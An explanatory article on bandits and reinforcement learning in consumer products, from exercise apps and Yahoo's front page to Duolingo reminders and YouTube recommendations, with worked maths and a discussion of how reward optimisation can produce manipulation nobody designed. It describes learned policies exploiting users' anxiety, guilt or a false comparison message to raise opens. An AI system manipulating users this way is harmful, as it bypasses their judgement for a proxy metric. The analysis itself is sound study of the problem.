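# Reinforcement learning on user behaviour in consumer products, and how it can produce manipulation nobody designed

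## Background: products that learn from what their users do

Many consumer products use software that learns from users' reactions what to show them next, such as a message, a video, a discount or a chatbot's reply. Engineers supply the options and a measure of success, such as clicks or minutes watched. The software learns, by trial or from records of past behaviour, which options raise that measure for each user. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which software learns from such a measure, called the reward. RL ranges from simple methods known as bandits to systems that plan across many sessions of use.

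Most of what these methods learn is mundane, such as the fact that runners like videos about running. The worry is that the software keeps doing whatever raises the metric it is trained on, and pressure, flattery or a small lie sometimes raises it. A product can then manipulate its users even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

### The loop

An exercise app might send each user one message every evening. It chooses among praise for recent workouts, a plain reminder to exercise, and a warning that the user is about to lose a streak (an unbroken run of active days, which the app counts and displays). The software records a 1 if the user opens the app within an hour and a 0 otherwise.

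At seven o'clock the software collects the context, which is the information it has about the user and the moment: the length of the streak, the day of the week, and the last few messages and what followed each of them. It picks a message using its policy, the rule for choosing an action in a given context, and sends it. An hour later it receives the 1 or 0 as its reward, the number it is trained to maximize. Overnight it adjusts the policy so that messages that led to opens become more likely in similar contexts. The next evening it repeats the process with the updated policy, and the user has also changed slightly after receiving another message.

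The user state is whatever about a person affects their later responses, including habits, mood, beliefs and preferences. The app has only indirect evidence of this state, such as a run of ignored messages, but every message it sends may change the state.

A company that makes an exercise app wants its users to exercise more and stay healthier, but those results take months to show. The company therefore rewards a proxy, a quick signal that stands in for the slow one, such as whether people open the app. Social media companies are in the same position. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a platform has no good way to trace one decision about one post to its long-term effect, but it gets immediate feedback on whether the user engaged with each post in a feed.

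The software also needs exploration, which means sometimes trying options it does not currently rate highest. Suppose praise happens to get an open on the first evening, and the other two messages don't on the second and third. If the app sent only praise from then on, it would collect no more data on the other two messages and could not correct its ratings if one of them actually worked better.

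Companies also run their own experiments. In an A/B test, they randomly split users into two groups, give one the current version of the product and the other a changed version, and compare the figures. Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by engagement* that, in platforms' comparisons, feeds sorted by predicted engagement consistently produce substantially higher long-run retention and more time spent than chronological feeds. Because managers keep the version with the better numbers, A/B testing is in effect a second, slower loop around the first. A feature that wins by pestering people can therefore survive even if the product contains no learning algorithm.

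Real exercise apps work much like the imaginary one. Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017), in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, gave 27 sedentary patients an app that measured their walking. Seven got the same reminder once a week. For the other twenty, the software chose one of four options each morning: a negative message telling the patient to exercise, praise for progress towards the patient's own weekly goal, praise for doing better than "the average person in your group", or no message. The reward was the minutes the patient walked on the following day divided by the minutes walked on the day before.

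For three months the software chose by a fixed, partly random rule. After that, a linear regression, refitted every day on all the data so far, predicted the reward for each option, and the software drew one at random, with the better-rated options more likely. The researchers kept every option's probability above 10%, a simple form of exploration. Patients who received the learned messages walked more and faster over time, while the control group did not. This is weak evidence that the learning itself made the difference, because there were only seven controls and they also received far fewer messages.

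### Ranking, bandits and full reinforcement learning

People often use "the algorithm" or "reinforcement learning" for three methods that differ in what they can discover and in what they count.

In supervised ranking, a model trained on past records estimates how likely a user is to click on each item, and the system sorts the items with the likeliest first. In the exercise app, an engineer would fit a model to last year's messages. If it predicted a 20% chance that the user would open a message of praise, 25% for the reminder and 35% for the streak warning, the app would send the warning.

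Large feeds add more stages around this core. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes four: moderation removes items that break the rules, a fast first pass picks candidates from what may be billions of items, a ranking model scores each candidate, and a last step reorders the list for other goals such as variety. The score usually combines several predictions. Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute reconstructs it from company statements and leaked documents, multiplied the predicted probability of each type of interaction, such as a like or a comment, by a weight that staff had set by hand. It then added up the results and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting.

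A contextual bandit chooses an action and receives the reward for that action only, so it has to explore alternatives, which a pure ranking model doesn't. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes bandits as a framework for algorithms that make decisions over time under uncertainty. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the study protocol for HeartSteps II, another exercise app, gives an example. Every night, a bandit uses each participant's responses to earlier walking suggestions to reset the probabilities of sending suggestions the next day. Someone who responds in the morning at home gets more suggestions in that setting, and someone who stops responding gets fewer, which gives that person a rest.

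What a contextual bandit leaves out is the future. It credits tonight's message with tonight's open and with nothing after that. Full RL also counts later rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards over the whole run of decisions. Practitioners commonly shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total for one user is

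r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on.

A two-evening example shows the difference. Suppose the streak warning has a 35% chance of getting the user to open the app tonight but irritates them, so that tomorrow's chance falls to 10%. Praise has a 20% chance tonight and leaves tomorrow's at 35%. With γ at 0.9, the warning is worth 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.44 and praise is worth 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.515. The bandit sends the warning, while full RL sends praise and avoids irritating the user. But suppose the warning instead makes the user anxious about the streak, and anxious users open the app more, so that tomorrow's chance rises to 50%. The warning is then worth 0.80, and the best policy by this measure is one that makes people anxious. A bandit could also make them anxious as a side effect of maximising tonight's opens, but only full RL counts the later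 opens caused by that anxiety toward the warning's value.

Many of the feeds described as RL in public debate are mostly supervised ranking. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, almost every recommendation algorithm on social media mainly aims to rank content by how likely the user is to engage with it, and Cunningham gives the same account. The code that X (formerly Twitter) has published for its "For You" feed works this way. A transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) predicts engagement probabilities for each post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of them. X announced this version in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, so this method is still in use.

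However, Carroll (2023) wrote in the abstract of a talk, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, that many recommender systems "have switched" to optimising long-term engagement with approaches such as RL. The abstract names no systems, and the published descriptions support the narrower view for the core of the feed. The boundary is also less clear in practice. Some platforms build in exploration (TikTok is known for it), and a company creates a feedback loop, whatever it calls its method, when it retrains its ranking model on clicks from a feed that the same model arranged.

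Even in research, a system's label is a poor guide to how it works. Yom-Tov and colleagues put "reinforcement learning" in their title, then explain that they mostly predicted the immediate effect of each message and that their method is "more of a 'contextual bandit'". They thought modelling the patient's changing state could be very useful but would need more data than they could expect to have. A later survey of such apps, *User Models for Personalized Physical Activity Interventions*, nonetheless describes their system as maximising cumulative activity.

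### What counts as manipulation

Researchers have no agreed definition of manipulation by AI systems. Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger reviewed existing definitions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) and found that they are based on four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They propose that a system manipulates a person if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change them, and does so intentionally and covertly.

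There is an incentive for a behaviour when it would raise the reward in training. The incentive depends on the reward and the users, and it exists whether or not the software ever finds the behaviour. If anxious users open the exercise app more often, there is an incentive to make users anxious.

Covertness concerns what the user fails to notice. The user can see the streak warning on the phone, but can't see that the app sends it on Sundays because that is when it works on them. A more recent definition, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), relies entirely on covertness, treating AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. That seems to give covertness too much weight. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts it as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. In everyday life, a relative who lays on guilt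 is often entirely open about it.

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger leave harm out of their proposed definition of manipulation. An app's push towards a daily walk may be hidden even if it does the person good. Keeping harm separate lets one ask whether an app manipulated someone before asking how much it matters.

Intent causes the most trouble because it normally refers to a mind that had a plan. In the exercise app, the designers wrote three innocuous messages, and nobody chose to send the streak warning to the most anxious users. Training made the warning more likely for those users because opens followed, and the resulting policy is a table of numbers with no entry for anxiety. Observers who see only the outcome tend to assume that someone planned it. The Knight First Amendment Institute discusses online ads that feature earwax and toenail fungus. These ads are probably the result of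 optimisation for clicks, though they look like the work of someone who enjoys disgusting people. So few people click on any ad that if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the ad engine records a success, and it records nothing about the viewers who recoiled.

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger judge intent by how the system behaves. On their account, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts, a system has intent if one can understand it as engaged in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". It need not think like a human. This condition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. An app that reliably finds the users who can't resist a warning may be manipulating them, whereas an app that sends one badly timed warning at random is not. An investigator can in principle test for intent in this sense, for instance by retraining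 the app on a different reward and checking whether the pattern disappears. Borderline cases are harder to settle. Full RL, which estimates what a message will lead to days later, resembles planning, and a bandit that tallies opens for three messages resembles it much less, but the definition gives no cutoff.

Another option is to drop the requirement of intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues for a concept of manipulation without intention, under which the algorithm is the manipulator and the company has a duty to take precautions before releasing it. This puts responsibility in a sensible place, but it requires some other way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence, since almost everything an app shows affects somebody.

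Persuasion, in the usual sense, offers reasons the other person can inspect and reject. "You have walked on four of the past five days, and your plan says five" is persuasion if it is true. A nudge changes how a choice appears without removing any option, as when the app schedules its reminder for the hour when the user said she likes to run. People may not notice a nudge, so covertness alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from a nudge. A helpful nudge serves a goal the person already has, and she would be unlikely to object if someone explained how it worked. Manipulation works by bypassing her judgement, and it often stops working once she understands it.

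The diabetes study shows how hard the sorting can be. On average, the message that most increased the next day's walking told patients that they were exercising more than the average person in their group. Yom-Tov and colleagues had not divided the patients into groups, and they acknowledge that the messages "did not necessarily reflect reality", since they had placed no constraints on what the algorithm could send. The patients shared the study's goal, and blood sugar fell further among those who received the learned messages, but the most effective message referred to a group that did not exist. People wrote that message, and the algorithm that learned when to send it had no data showing that it was untrue.

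## How a bandit chooses a message for each user

Bandits take their name from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to spend some coins on bad machines to find a good one.

The exercise app has the same problem with its three messages. Suppose it has sent each one 100 times, to users picked at random. Users opened the praise 20 times, the plain reminder 15 times and the streak warning 30 times. The app could exploit these results by sending everybody the warning from now on. But because the samples are small, there is still about a 5% chance that praise is the better message. Finding out takes more exploration, which will probably lose the app some opens.

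Researchers call that loss "regret". *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) defines it as the reward expected from always making the best choice minus the reward expected from the algorithm's choices. If the observed rates are right, 300 warnings would have brought in about 90 opens. The app's even split brought in 65, so its regret so far is about 25 opens.

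The simplest bandit, ε-greedy, sends a random message a small fraction ε of the time (say 10%) and the best-rated message otherwise. It works, but it wastes sends because it tries a clearly bad message as often as a close runner-up. Thompson sampling and LinUCB explore more when they are less certain how well a message will perform.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, which Slivkins treats as the start of the whole field. It represents what the app knows about each message's open rate as a probability distribution. For a reward of 1 or 0, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its density at an open rate p is proportional to

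pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

and its mean is a/(a + b). Each message starts at Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so every open rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. An open adds 1 to a, and an ignored message adds 1 to b. This is Bayes' rule at work: an open has probability p and an ignored message has probability 1 − p, so multiplying by either one only raises an exponent.

After the app has sent each message 100 times, the distributions are Beta(21, 81) for praise, Beta(16, 86) for the reminder and Beta(31, 71) for the warning, with means of 0.21, 0.16 and 0.30. To choose the next message, the app draws one random number from each distribution and sends the message with the highest draw. It sends the warning if the draws are 0.23, 0.14 and 0.28, but praise if they are 0.27, 0.17 and 0.25.

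Under this rule, the app's probability of sending a message equals the probability that the message is the best one, given the data so far. At present the warning would get about 94% of sends, praise about 5% and the reminder less than 1%. As the counts grow, the distributions narrow and exploration automatically tapers off.

So far the app has treated all users alike. Suppose half of them are new and half are long-standing, and the same 300 sends divide like this:

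| Message | Opens, all users | Opens, new users | Opens, long-standing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 20 of 100 | 14 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Reminder | 15 of 100 | 8 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Streak warning | 30 of 100 | 5 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The simplest contextual bandit runs a separate copy of Thompson sampling for each group. New users now get praise about nine times in ten, and long-standing users get the warning almost every time. The best single message earns 0.30 opens per send. A policy of praise for new users and warnings for long-standing ones earns (0.28 + 0.50)/2 = 0.39, or 30% more. (The real gain would probably be a little smaller, since the same counts both picked the winners and estimated how good they are.)

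The app has, in effect, identified the users who are afraid of losing a streak, though nobody designed it to do so and its only data are account age and a count of opens. The count would look the same if long-standing users simply found the warning useful, so an engineer reading the table couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### LinUCB

Separate tallies stop working when the context includes more variables. Ten ranges of streak length, seven days of the week and four times of day make 280 groups. With three messages, the bandit would have to learn 840 open rates, and most groups would have almost no data.

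Li and colleagues, working on Yahoo's front page, proposed LinUCB (the letters stand for "linear upper confidence bound") to share data between similar contexts. It assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers describing the context. For each message it computes

score = x′θ̂ + α√(x′A⁻¹x)

and sends the message with the highest score. The symbols are:

- x is the context, written as a column of d numbers, and x′ is the same numbers written as a row.
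- θ̂ is a column of d estimated weights for this message. Multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up gives x′θ̂, the predicted reward.
- A is a d-by-d matrix that records which contexts the message has already been tried in. It starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and every send adds xx′ to it. A⁻¹ is its inverse.
- √(x′A⁻¹x) measures uncertainty. It is large when the message has gone to few users like this one.
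- α sets how much the uncertainty counts. At zero, the app never explores on purpose.

The weights are θ̂ = A⁻¹b, where b is the sum of the contexts of past sends, each multiplied by its reward. This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with the weights pulled slightly towards zero.

In the exercise app, x is (1, 0) for a new user and (0, 1) for a long-standing one. Each message has gone to 50 users of each kind, so both diagonal entries of A are 51 and the uncertainty term is √(1/51) = 0.14. With α = 1, the scores for a new user are 14/51 + 0.14 = 0.41 for praise, 0.30 for the reminder and 0.24 for the warning, so the app sends praise. For a long-standing user, the warning scores highest, at 0.63.

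Suppose a copywriter adds a fourth message. It has no data, so its predicted reward is 0, but its uncertainty term is 1, which makes its total score of 1 the highest. The app sends it to the next new user. If new users keep ignoring it, the uncertainty term shrinks to 0.71, 0.58, 0.50, 0.45 and then 0.41. After that fifth failure, its score is just below the score for praise, so the app goes back to sending praise.

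A value for α can also be derived from the theory behind LinUCB. If the linear assumption holds and the observations are independent, setting α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) keeps the true expected reward within the uncertainty term of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, α is about 2.4. Li and colleagues note that this value may be larger than an application needs, and they tuned α on a day of real traffic instead.

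Both algorithms still depend on engineers to choose the context. A "latent bandit" depends on them less because it assumes that each user belongs to one of a few hidden types and infers the type from the user's responses. Suppose the app already knows that one type opens messages at the new users' rates and another at the long-standing users' rates, and that a stranger is equally likely to be either. If the stranger ignores praise on two evenings and opens a warning on the third, the probability that they belong to the warning-prone type rises from 50% to 88%.

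Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson (2026) explain in *Latent Order Bandits* that this approach is useful because some users interact with a service only a handful of times, too few to learn their tastes from scratch. Their version needs to know only how each type of user ranks the options, so two people can belong to the same type if they rank films the same way but give them different star ratings. They have tested it in simulations and on real ratings. A company that used such a method to choose its messages could find the users who respond to pressure without collecting any personal details.

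### Testing a new policy on old data

Before a company deploys a new policy, it wants to know how well the policy would perform. Old records can only partly answer this, because they show how users reacted to the messages the app sent, but not how they would have reacted to others. Estimating a new policy's performance from data collected under an old one is called off-policy evaluation.

Inverse propensity weighting solves the problem when the old policy chose at random and the company recorded the odds. The propensity is the probability with which the old policy chose the message it sent. The method keeps the sends where the new policy would have made the same choice, divides each reward by its propensity, and averages over all sends:

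estimate = (1/n) × the sum of (reward ÷ propensity) over matching sends

where n is the total number of sends, matching or not.

Suppose the app has logged 900 sends, each chosen uniformly from the three messages, so every propensity is 1/3. The new policy would have chosen the same message in 300 of them, and users opened 90 of those. Each open counts three times because it also represents two similar occasions when the app happened to send a different message. The estimated open rate under the new policy is therefore 90 × 3/900 = 0.30.

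The estimate is right on average but noisy. In this example its standard error is 0.03, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.36. A live test of the new policy on 900 sends would have a standard error of about 0.015. The noise grows quickly as propensities shrink. With 100 messages instead of three, only about nine of the 900 sends would match, each open among them would count a hundred times, and the standard error would be around 0.18. If the old policy never sent a certain message, weighting cannot show how that message would have performed.

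This is one reason to keep some randomness in a product permanently. *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (Guo, Xu and Murphy, 2023) explains that a minimum probability for every action is desirable in clinical trials and many other applications, partly so that researchers can analyse the data afterwards. If every message has at least a 10% chance of being sent, no open can count more than ten times. Thompson sampling provides some randomness by itself, but it can make some choices very rarely. LinUCB provides none, since it always makes the same choice from the same data and context.

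Li and colleagues used a simpler related method called replay, which goes through a log of uniformly random choices, keeps only the events where the new algorithm would have made the same choice, and takes a plain average of their outcomes. In the example that is 90/300, again 0.30. Replay also works for an algorithm that is still learning, because the algorithm can train on the kept events in order, as if it had made those choices itself. Li and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased if visits are independent. With K options, replay keeps only about one in K logged events.

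### Bandits in real products

Yahoo's front page featured one news story with a large picture and a summary, chosen from a small pool that editors maintained. In May 2009, the site showed randomly chosen stories from the pool to a random sample of its visitors. Li and colleagues then replayed about 36 million of these displays to see how well different bandits would have picked the story. The context started as more than a thousand facts about each visitor, including gender, age, location and past reading on Yahoo. The researchers reduced these to six numbers, most of which measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers.

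On visits where the site would show the story with the best current estimate, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy bandit that ignored who the visitor was. Nearly all of that gain came from telling readers apart. An upper-confidence-bound bandit with no information about visitors did no better than ε-greedy, but running a separate copy of it for each of the five groups gained 11.6%. How a bandit explored mattered more on the visits the algorithms learned from, where the upper-confidence-bound bandit with no visitor information beat ε-greedy by 18.3%. One story's click rate rose from 1.31 to 3.03 times the average for random choices when an algorithm chose who saw it. These are all replay results, and a live test could have come out differently.

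Netflix applied the same idea to the picture that advertises a film. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues) describes a contextual bandit that chooses from up to a few dozen images per title, based on what the member has watched, their country and language, the device and the time of day. Somebody who watches a lot of romances might see *Good Will Hunting* advertised with a picture of Matt Damon and Minnie Driver, while a comedy fan might see Robin Williams.

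The system sometimes picks an image at random and logs the probability of that choice, so the engineers can screen new algorithms by replaying the logged data. They then ran an A/B test comparing the system with a bandit that chose one winning image for everybody. Chandrashekar and colleagues report a "significant lift" in the company's core metrics but don't give its size. The improvement was larger for titles the member had never interacted with, which would make sense if an image matters most to people who know nothing else about the title.

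The language-learning app Duolingo had a harder problem, because its reminders become less effective with repetition. The company describes its system in a blog post, *Hi, it's Duo*, and in Yancey and Settles's research paper, *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. Its engineers first analysed about 200 million practice reminders sent over roughly five weeks and confirmed that a reminder works best on people who haven't seen it before, and that the novelty fades. An ordinary bandit would find the best reminder and keep sending it.

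The "recovering" part of the algorithm lowers a reminder's score just after the learner has seen it and lets the score climb back over time. Duolingo borrowed the shape of the recovery from the forgetting curve it uses to decide when learners should review a word. A simple version of such a rule is

adjusted score = s − γ × 2^(−d/h)

where s is the message's ordinary score, d is the number of days since this user last saw it, γ is the size of the initial penalty and h is the number of days it takes the penalty to halve. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

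Suppose the exercise app uses open rates as the ordinary scores: 0.30 for the warning, 0.20 for praise and 0.15 for the reminder, with γ at 0.2 and h at five days. If the user got the warning yesterday, its score today is 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13, so the app sends praise, which scores 0.20. Tomorrow praise is penalised because it was just sent, and the warning has recovered only to 0.148, so the app sends the reminder, which scores 0.15. The evening after that, the warning has the highest score again. The rule varies the messages while still returning to the strongest one. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) study the mathematics of this kind of problem in *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, with live-stream shopping and promotions in mind.

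"Sleeping" refers to messages that are sometimes unavailable. Some Duolingo reminders make sense only on Mondays, or only for a learner who has bet on keeping a streak. Learners with long streaks tend to do a lesson whatever the app sends them, so a reminder written for them looks more effective than it is. The engineers therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

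Duolingo used to pick reminders from its pool at random. It reports that within weeks of testing the bandit, more learners were completing lessons more often, and tens of thousands of new learners had come back to their lessons. In the same post, Duolingo jokes that most people have swiped away one of these reminders and "probably felt a bit guilty". The bandit counts a completed lesson as a success whether or not guilt contributed to it.

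A suggestion from HeartSteps II, the walking app described earlier, may add steps in the next half hour but also make the person a little more tired of suggestions. The bandit weighs the expected benefit of each suggestion against a penalty for this burden, which rises with the number of suggestions the person has had recently. If a suggestion is expected to add, say, 40 steps and the penalty is equivalent to 10, sending it is worthwhile. After a week of constant suggestions, the penalty might be 60, and it would be better not to send one.

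Health apps also have trouble observing the context. Guo and colleagues give the example of Sense2Stop, a study of people quitting smoking, in which software used body sensors to estimate whether each person was stressed. Errors in such estimates distort what a bandit learns. If the exercise app mistook one user in five for the wrong type, the open rate for warnings would appear to be 42% among "long-standing" users and 18% among "new" ones, when the true figures are 50% and 10%. Guo and colleagues show that standard bandits can keep making serious mistakes in this situation however much data they collect. They propose a correction, which they tested in simulations.

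Bandits of this kind need a fairly short, stable list of options, so that each one comes up often enough to learn about. Yue, Xie and colleagues (2022) give this reason for not using a bandit at Twitter in *Learning to Rank for Push Notifications Using Pairwise Expected Regret*, since most notifications there were about newly written posts. They used supervised ranking instead, which can score a post that nobody has seen yet. Wording and pictures suit bandits better, because a company can reuse the same reminder or image thousands of times. Bandits therefore often end up deciding how a product approaches a person, and most of the opportunities for pressure and flattery are in that decision.

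Contextual bandits are an old method that is still in use. *Bandits and Agents*, Dubach's blog post about the recommendation systems of Netflix and Spotify in 2026, lists them among the "classical" techniques that respond in microseconds and cost a fraction of a cent per query. Language models can handle more complicated requests but cost far more to run.

### The assumption that the user stays the same

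An ordinary bandit assumes that today's action does not change how the user will respond tomorrow. Carlsson and colleagues state this assumption for their own model, in which the reward for a given user depends only on the action chosen, not on the time. Li and colleagues similarly treat visits as independent, which they think is reasonable for different users, but it is much less reasonable for one person who gets a message every evening. Yan, in *Push Notifications*, points out that unwelcome messages can lead people to turn notifications off or delete the app, and the company then permanently loses its way of reaching them.

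Duolingo's recovery rule and the HeartSteps burden penalty each relax the assumption to account for one effect that the engineers expected. Engineers don't correct for effects they haven't thought of, such as a user's growing dread of Sunday evenings.

Adding more history to the context helps only partly. If the exercise app records how many warnings a user has received this month, the bandit can learn that people respond differently after twenty of them and choose its next message accordingly. But when it chose the first warning, it did not consider how the next nineteen would affect the user.

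The assumption also limits what old data can show. In the 900 logged sends, each user got the warning about one evening in three, so the estimate of 0.30 describes people who are used to a mixture of messages. Under the new policy, a long-standing user would get the warning every evening. After three months, they might have stopped noticing it or might be opening the app out of worry. The log contains no users who got the warning every evening for that long.

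## How reinforcement learning plans across many sessions

Full RL tries to learn from data how each message changes the rewards available later, instead of assuming that the user stays the same.

### A product as a Markov decision process

The mathematical model behind full RL is the Markov decision process (MDP). For the exercise app it has five parts:

- The state s describes the user this evening.
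- The action a is the message the app sends.
- The reward r is 1 if the user opens the app and 0 otherwise.
- The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that a user in state s who gets message a will be in state s′ tomorrow.
- The discount factor γ applies once per evening. At 0.9, an open a month from now counts for 0.04 of an open tonight. At 0.99 it counts for 0.74.

"Markov" means that tomorrow's state depends only on today's state and message, so the state has to include any history that matters, such as the number of recent warnings. In practice the state is a summary of what the app has recorded. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) argues that the inputs to a company's existing ranking model are usually a good enough state, because the company's engineers have already worked out which facts predict what users do.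 One model has to serve all users, because hardly any single user generates enough data to learn from.

The transition probabilities are new here, and nobody knows them in advance. A company can estimate them from its records and then calculate the best policy, or it can skip the estimation and learn directly which actions tend to lead to high totals.

### Learning what an action is worth

A value function gives the total discounted reward expected from a given state onwards. V(s) is the expected total if the app follows a fixed policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the app sends message a tonight and follows the policy after that. If the app had Q for the best possible policy, it could plan months ahead just by sending the message with the highest Q each evening.

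Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. After each evening it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the messages a′ available tomorrow, and η is a small step size. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. It compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made up of tonight's actual reward and the estimated value of the state the user ended up in.

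Suppose the app rates a streak warning at 3.0 for a user with a ten-day streak. It sends one, and the user opens the app, so r is 1. But the user has now just had a warning, and the best next message for a user in that state is rated only 2.0. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate of the warning's value is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8. With η at 0.1, the warning's rating drops from 3.0 to 2.98. A bandit would have raised its rating of the warning, because the user opened the app.

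Each update covers only one evening, but over many updates, distant consequences still affect the ratings of the messages that caused them. If people who have had twenty warnings tend to delete the app, the low value of that state first lowers the rating of the twentieth warning, then the nineteenth, and eventually the first. Later gains raise the ratings of earlier messages in the same way, whatever produced those gains.

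A variant called SARSA replaces the maximum with the rating of the message the app actually sends tomorrow. It therefore estimates the value of the current policy, which the app improves by picking the highest-rated message. Large products have too many states to list in a table, so they use a neural network to estimate the ratings instead.

### Policy gradients and old logs

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

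G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, G is the discounted total of the rewards that followed, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Actions followed by large totals therefore become more likely.

Suppose the app currently sends warnings half the time, praise 30% of the time and reminders 20% of the time. It sends a warning, and the opens that follow add up to a discounted total of 3. With a step size of 0.1 and a standard way of turning scores into probabilities, the chance of a warning rises from 50% to about 56%. The user might have opened the app on most of those evenings anyway, but REINFORCE credits the warning with all the opens that followed. Only averaging over many users separates the effect of the message from everything else.

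The formula also assumes that the policy being trained chose the actions, but companies usually have logs from an older policy. To correct for this, they can extend the weighting from off-policy evaluation to sequences. Each user's weight is then the product, over all the evenings, of the new policy's probability of each action divided by the old policy's. These weights can quickly become very large. If the old policy chose uniformly among three messages and the new one sends warnings 90% of the time, a user who got seven warnings in a row has a weight of 2.7⁷, or about 1,050. Only one user in 2,187 would have had such a week, yet on average these users would supply nearly half of the total weight.

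Chen and colleagues dealt with this at YouTube in the late 2010s by keeping only one ratio per action and accepting some bias in return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the simulation they used to show why a correction matters. It had ten items worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy showed the worst ones most often. A learner without the correction gave items credit for being shown often and settled mostly on the middling ones, while a learner with the correction found the best item. By the survey's formula, the uncorrected learner would show the best item less than 5% of the time, as often as the worst.

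A second change, the "top-K" correction, accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once. When one item was worth 10 points, another 9 and the rest 1, the ordinary correction put all its probability on the first. The top-K version split the probability roughly 60–40 between the two good ones, which is more useful for filling a page. Chen and colleagues then tested the changes on live users one after another, using each version as the control for the next, so the gains can't simply be added up.

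More recent work tries to keep more of the ratios. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender on logged listening sessions. The reward was 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for how much of the track the person heard. Keeping several ratios gave a higher estimated reward per session than keeping one. These estimates come from old data, and the system has not had a live test.

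### Putting a value on a list

Ie and colleagues, also working on YouTube, used a value function and faced a different problem because each action on a homepage is a whole list of videos. Choosing ten from 300 candidates gives more than a billion billion possible lists, and Q-learning would need a rating for every one.

Their method, SlateQ, gets around this by assuming that the user picks at most one video from the list and that the others leave no mark on the user. The value of a list is then

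Q(s, list) = the sum over videos i of P(user picks i | list) × Q(s, i)

so the system only has to learn a value for each video. If three videos have a 50%, 30% and 10% chance of being picked and long-term values of 10, 20 and 40 minutes, the list is worth 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 minutes, counting no pick as zero. The existing click model supplies the probabilities.

In a simulation small enough to allow a separate rating for each of the 1,140 possible lists, SlateQ scored 6.3% higher than random recommendations, while the method that rated whole lists scored 2.2% higher. In another simulation, systems that planned ahead recommended much better documents than systems that maximised immediate engagement. Planning served the simulated users well because the researchers had designed them to stay longer when they were shown good documents.

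The live test ran on YouTube's homepage for three weeks. The state was the user's history and profile, the action was the list of recommended videos, and the reward was engagement, added up over a limited number of days. Since people return at irregular intervals, the discount on future engagement depended on the time between visits. Ie and colleagues used SARSA and kept the production system's network design and inputs, so the main difference was the switch from immediate to long-term engagement. Users in the test group spent more time per session than users of the heavily tuned production system, and the gain was consistent and statistically significant. The paper plots the gain but doesn't state its size in the text.

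### Whether to send a notification at all

An app that maximises tonight's opens should always send a notification, because only sent notifications can be opened. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RL at Twitter to weigh those opens against the risk that people would later ignore notifications or switch them off.

The state was the user's type (one of six, based on past behaviour with notifications), the number of notifications in a row the user had opened or ignored, and the predicted chance that they would open the next one. The action was to send it or not. The reward was 1 for each open, with future opens discounted.

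Suppose a user is expected to open a discounted total of 2.00 future notifications if Twitter sends nothing now. If Twitter sends a notification and the user ignores it, that total falls to 1.95. If the user opens it, the total rises to 2.20, and the open itself adds 1, making 3.20. If the chance of an open is p, sending is worth 3.20p + 1.95(1 − p), which exceeds 2.00 only when p is above 4%. O'Brien and colleagues calculated such a threshold for every combination of user type and run of opens or ignored messages. They estimated how open rates changed after each kind of run, then solved the Markov decision process backwards from a distant end date. The live system looked up the resulting thresholds in a table.

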